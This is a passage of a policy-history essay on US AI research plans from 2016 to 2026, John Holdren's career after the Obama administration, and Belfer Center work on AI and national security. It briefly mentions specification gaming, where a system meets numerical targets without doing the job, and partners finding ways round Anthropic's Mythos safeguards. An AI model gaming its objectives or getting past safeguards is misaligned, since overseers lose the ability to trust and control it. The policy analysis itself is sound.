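Under the Biden administration, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* referred to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which might come about through self-modifying AI or other means. The council's committee had called such risks speculative in 2016. Officials now conceded that they were difficult to quantify and asked for more research. Ryan Hagemann had urged officials in 2016 not to talk about catastrophe before anyone could measure the risk.

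The 2023 update gave researchers less guidance, since it dropped the four topics and put nothing as specific in their place, although it called for formal verification and better testing of AI in general. It also listed "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the job, among the long-term risks. In 2016 the task force had treated the underlying problem, goal misspecification, as an ordinary hazard of present systems, which was the better classification because even a simple cleaning robot can game its reward.

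In 2025 the second Trump administration set out to replace Biden's plan. From 29 April to 29 May, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, invited comments on how to rewrite the plan to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects the 333 responses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted "unlocking AI" to become the guiding goal. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) said that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. This is truer of the plan's emphasis than of its text, since Trump's officials had kept all seven of Obama's strategies and Biden's had kept all eight of Trump's.

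The new plan does not appear to have come out. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for it that July. Six months later, the House Science Committee prepared a briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), for a hearing with Kratsios, who by then directed OSTP. On the new plan, it mentioned only the recommendation and the call for comments. In August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had to deliver an AI plan, probably this one. The White House list of OSTP releases from late May to the end of October 2026 does not include it.

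Some of the 2016 safety agenda has continued in the Action Plan. According to the House Science Committee's summary, the Action Plan calls for agencies to prioritise research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), keeping AI systems under human control, and resistance to attack. The 2016 plan included interpretability and resistance to attack under similar names, and its work on confinement overlaps with the research on human control.

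### Which recommendations the government carried out

The 2019 research plan deliberately left out regulation and governance, so the policy report's recommendations on those subjects had to be pursued in other ways, and some were. The Department of Transportation issued new guidance on automated vehicles in October 2018, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published assessments of how they would build safety into design and testing. This was in keeping with the gradual approach of 2016, and it left companies to decide whether to publish an assessment.

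Recommendation 10, on milestones, is hard to judge. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the subcommittee that Felten announced in 2016 was still responsible in 2023 for watching for "the arrival of important technology milestones". Neither update of the research plan has a section on how close any milestone was. Any reports to senior officials may have stayed internal, in which case the public learned little from an exercise that was partly meant to inform it. Some of the milestones have since been reached. Researchers in 2016 had mentioned transfer learning and a single method that could do the work of several, and one language model can now translate Chinese into French, write a poem in Russian and debug software.

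The government has come closer to monitoring AI in other countries, as Recommendation 11 asked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025, tests American and foreign models. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts evaluations of three Chinese systems: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI evaluated Kimi K3's cyber capabilities jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center report found no public record of how agencies use the results.

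Recommendation 12 was that companies keep the government informed of their progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISI is now the industry's main point of contact for testing and works through voluntary agreements.

Voluntary contact can still matter. In March 2026, people involved in the discussions said leaders of the AI company Anthropic had described their new system, Mythos, to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon", the Wilson Center reports. In June, after Anthropic's partners found ways round its safeguards, the administration temporarily restricted access for people outside the United States. The subcommittee had hoped for this sort of early notice, but Anthropic gave it by choice, and the arrangement offers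 no protection if a company stays silent.

### The 2016 judgments in December 2026

Holdren and Smith forecast that machines with broad human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years, and ten of those years remain. The forecast already looks too confident, because language models now do some of the things that researchers in 2016 offered as signs that General AI was approaching. It could still prove correct, because a model can translate, write poems and debug software yet fall short of a person at other cognitive tasks.

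The committee thought superintelligence should have little impact on policy, but the White House website now lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities. SI presumably means superintelligence, and if so, the subject has become a national goal. But the slogan describes a race to win, while the committee was writing about the fear of losing control. A government can pursue superintelligence without taking that fear seriously.

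The restriction on Mythos more directly tests the committee's claim that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. Officials limited who could use the system because of what it could do, which concerns about privacy or road safety would not have led them to do. The committee could reply that its claim was about machines beyond human control, while the danger here was human misuse. It had also limited the claim to the "near-to-medium term", and a decade may be about the longest period that phrase can cover.

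## Holdren's return to the Belfer Center and his work since 2017

Holdren returned to Harvard eighteen months before the Trump administration began revising the research plan in August 2018. Harvard Kennedy School appointed him, from 15 February 2017, to the Teresa and John Heinz professorship of environmental policy, which he had held before joining the Obama administration. He also became co-director of the Belfer Center's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (STPP), alongside the geologist Daniel Schrag.

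The Belfer Center's press release that day focused on climate and science policy, including Holdren's part in the agreement with China to limit carbon emissions. Neither the centre nor the Kennedy School mentioned AI, although the two White House documents were only four months old. The omission is weak evidence of Holdren's own interests, since he was taking up a chair in environmental policy and press officers presumably chose what to emphasise.

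The physicist Harvey Brooks founded STPP, which does research, trains students and advises policymakers on problems that require scientific knowledge. When the Belfer Center announced Schrag's appointment during the Obama years, it listed the programme's fields as technology innovation, nuclear non-proliferation and safety, climate, cybersecurity, and globalisation and development. AI would fit easily under two or three of these.

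STPP has mostly worked on energy, the Arctic and nuclear weapons, often jointly with other parts of the centre. The Belfer Center (2021) reported that STPP shared the Arctic Initiative with the Environment and Natural Resources Program, and shared Managing the Atom, a nuclear project, with that programme and the International Security Program. Its energy technology work that year focused on deep cuts in carbon emissions in China, India and the United States.

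### Two interviews from 2017

Fred Guterl interviewed Holdren for Scientific American in mid-December 2016, two months after the AI documents came out. The magazine published the interview as *Exit Interview* (2017) on the day before Obama left office. They talked about climate change, coal, fusion, Mars, unreliable research and brain science. AI does not come up in the published version, which the magazine edited down to 32 minutes.

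Guterl and Holdren came closest to discussing AI when they talked about medical data. The Precision Medicine Initiative planned to gather health and genetic information from a million people, and Guterl asked whether that was wise when hackers were so active. Holdren conceded that new technology might identify people in supposedly anonymous data, but thought the benefits of big data "justify taking some risks". Felten had cited the initiative as one of his reasons for the AI project. Holdren was therefore defending a programme that would rely on AI, but he discussed it as a question of privacy and consent.

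Holdren has also described how forecasts for fusion kept slipping. When he started working on it in 1966, people expected to have it by 1980. In 1980 they expected it in 2000, and by 2000 it was expected to be 35 years away. AI forecasters have a similar record, as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out. Fifty years of watching fusion forecasts fail may have made Holdren more willing to sign a letter calling human-level machines very unlikely within 20 years, but this is a guess, since he did not draw the comparison himself.

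Holdren still supported funding fusion research despite its slow progress. He thought it was "worth putting some money on the bet" because finding out whether fusion would work would not cost very much, though he did not claim to know that it would. Bostrom and Goodfellow had argued for AI safety research on similar grounds that summer, although their aim was to protect against a possible disaster rather than, like Holdren's, to pursue a possible new source of energy.

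The second interview, which Harvard Kennedy School published after Holdren's return, gave him a better opportunity to bring up AI. Asked for the Obama administration's greatest accomplishments in science and technology, he named nearly twenty initiatives, from advanced manufacturing and antibiotic resistance to the training of science teachers, but did not mention the AI reports. He did refer readers to a longer list of 100 achievements, and he may have considered a report and a plan less of an accomplishment than a funded programme.

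Holdren talked mainly about funding when discussing what Trump should do next. He expected deep cuts in basic research and said companies would never fully replace federal support for it. This was also the task force's main argument for a federal AI research plan. He also complained that nearly all the top science posts were still vacant. The Oxford critics had the same worry about the AI recommendations.

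### Climate, the Arctic and arms control

Holdren returned to the subjects he had worked on before 2009. He taught a course on energy and climate every year from 2017 to 2020, one on Arctic policy in 2018, and one on science and technology in domestic and international policy in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The science and technology course could have included AI, but *CV of John P Holdren* (Holdren, 2026) lists only the course titles.

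He also led the Arctic Initiative with Henry Lee, who directs the Environment and Natural Resources Program, and Halla Hrund Logadóttir, an Icelandic energy specialist who co-founded it. Some Belfer Center file names contain "AI year in review," where "AI" stands for Arctic Initiative. *Co-Directors*, a page from one such file, has Holdren's name at the top, which could mislead anyone researching his work on artificial intelligence.

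Outside Harvard, Holdren chaired the science and technology advisory group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, from 2017 to 2021. He joined the National Academies' Polar Research Board in 2022 and sat on a panel on climate change and health. From 2017 to 2023 he was a member of the National Academies' Intelligence Science and Technology Expert Group. Of his posts since 2017, this one is perhaps the most likely to have involved AI, but he records only that he was a member.

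He retired from his professorship at the end of June 2021 and became a research professor. That appointment ended in June 2026, and since July he has been professor emeritus. He has remained co-director of STPP. In late November 2026 the Belfer Center's web page *Science, Technology, and Public Policy* described him and Schrag as the programme's leaders and advertised a reading group on renewable energy and the electric grid, which Schrag was to host with the entrepreneur Michael Skelly.

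Holdren's CV lists fields of work ranging from aerospace engineering to science policy, but not AI. It includes 34 reports by Obama's council of outside science advisers, which he co-chaired, among them one on big data and privacy, but not the two AI documents. The omission may mean little, because he lists no other reports by the National Science and Technology Council either, and he keeps a full list of publications separately. Still, it fits the other evidence that his staff and the agencies did most of the work on the AI documents.

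No public statement by Holdren on AI from 2017 to 2026 has come to light, though he may have signed one of the many open letters on it. He has spoken publicly on other subjects. In August 2025, for example, he told Times Radio that Trump was "systematically dismantling" environmental research, in an interview that Harvard Kennedy School (2025) lists among its faculty's media appearances.

Holdren's lack of any comment on AI is a little surprising, given that he spent decades working on the control of nuclear weapons. People worried about AI often look to that history for lessons, as two researchers did in a study the Belfer Center published five months after he returned.

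### Allen and Chan's study of AI and national security

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the Belfer Center study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) on behalf of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). Jason Matheny, who had co-led the task force behind the 2016 research plan, was running that agency. The study is therefore linked to the White House work through Matheny, not Holdren. In its summary, the Belfer Center credits Allen and Chan and does not connect the study with STPP.

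The study begins by predicting that progress in AI will change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology did. Allen and Chan expected AI to make some military abilities much cheaper. For instance, a long-distance delivery drone might give a weak state or a terrorist group a kind of precision strike. Cyber operations that needed many skilled people might become largely automatic, with the tools for sale on the black market. They also expected convincing forgeries of audio and video to undermine trust in institutions, and small countries with a lead in AI to become much more powerful than their populations would suggest.

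The prediction about cyber operations has aged well enough that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, now checks models for such abilities.

To work out what the government should do, Allen and Chan looked at how it had handled four earlier technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. They were pessimistic about arms races. Fear of aerial bombing led to an 1899 treaty against weaponised aircraft, but countries soon abandoned their restraint and fought in the air during the First World War. Allen and Chan thought AI would be just as hard to resist. They considered it "likely impossible" to prevent its wider military use and thought governments should aim to manage it safely instead.

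Allen and Chan also discuss biological weapons, which the United States developed aggressively and then gave up voluntarily as they became cheaper and simpler to make. It presumably did so because cheap weapons help weak states most, and a country that is already strong gains little by helping to perfect them. The same reasoning applies to their example of the parcel drone. If AI gives weak states and terrorists abilities that only great powers used to have, the United States may have a selfish interest in restraint for at least some applications. Allen and Chan allow for this, since they wanted officials to consider which uses of AI a treaty should restrict, but it fits poorly with their comparison to aircraft.

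They were more hopeful about safety, finding that results improved in all four cases when the government created formal organisations to make the technology safer and gave them adequate resources. These included talented staff and enough authority to "win bureaucratic fights", as well as money and materials. Four cases cannot prove that the organisations caused the improvement. A government that sets up a safety agency may already have decided to be more careful, perhaps because of an accident, and might have done better anyway. Even so, it is hard to see how officials would make a technology safer without giving someone that job.

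Allen and Chan made 11 recommendations. Seven concerned American leadership and the peaceful use of AI, such as war games to find disruptive military uses and more money for basic research. The remaining four were about catastrophic risks:

- The National Security Council and the State Department should study which applications of AI to restrict by treaty.
- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should set up dedicated AI safety organisations.
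- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should fund fail-safe technology for AI systems.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency should look for technical ways to counter AI forgeries.

Allen and Chan went further than the policy report of nine months earlier, in which the White House subcommittee had left safety engineering to the professionals. They proposed assigning the work to particular agencies, wanted organisations with staff and power, and were willing to consider treaties.

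The safety office that Allen and Chan proposed inside the Pentagon would have had little power over companies that did not sell to the Pentagon. Yet companies and universities were making most of the advances in AI, and private spending on it far exceeded the government's. Allen and Chan partly recognised this problem when they drew lessons from the four cases and suggested that the government consider organisations for commercial AI too, but their formal recommendation covered only defence and intelligence. CAISI does work with companies, but only by voluntary agreement, so it lacks much of the authority they thought necessary.

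In answers on Reddit in August 2017, summarised by Nextgov, Allen said the White House had yet to deal with AI's military implications. This was a little unfair to Obama's officials, who had covered autonomous weapons, but they had nothing comparable to Allen and Chan's analysis of how AI might shift power between states.

### Other work at the centre

Matheny spoke about AI policy at Harvard some time after January 2017, while he still ran the intelligence research agency. Eric Rosenbach, a co-director of the Belfer Center who had been chief of staff at the Pentagon until 2017, moderated the event. The Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* is a record of it.

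More recently, the Belfer Center and the Power and AI Initiative at Harvard's engineering school published a policy brief on AI's electricity use, data centres and the American grid. REGlobal's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* reprints an extract. The subject is close to STPP's work, and Schrag's reading group also covered the grid, but neither fact is enough to credit the brief to STPP or either of its directors. The brief covers power stations and transmission lines, not whether people can control AI systems.

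The nearest thing to a link between STPP and the control of AI is a July 2025 meeting in Chicago, where about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met to draw up recommendations for preventing nuclear war. Francesca Giovannini, the executive director of Managing the Atom, which STPP shares with two other programmes, sat on the organising committee, according to the Nobel Laureate Assembly. So did the secretary general of Pugwash, for which Holdren gave the Nobel lecture in 1995. Holdren was not on the committee, but he may have been one of the 60 experts.

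*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in full by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes AI's risks as "unprecedented and serious" and, because AI makes mistakes, calls on nuclear-armed states to keep "meaningful and enhanced human control" over nuclear command. It also asks those states to allow more time for deciding whether a warning is reliable and, because people make mistakes too, to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

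The declaration does not define "meaningful" control, so the White House subcommittee's 2016 objection to the phrase still applies. The two-person rule is at least specific enough for a government to know whether it has complied.
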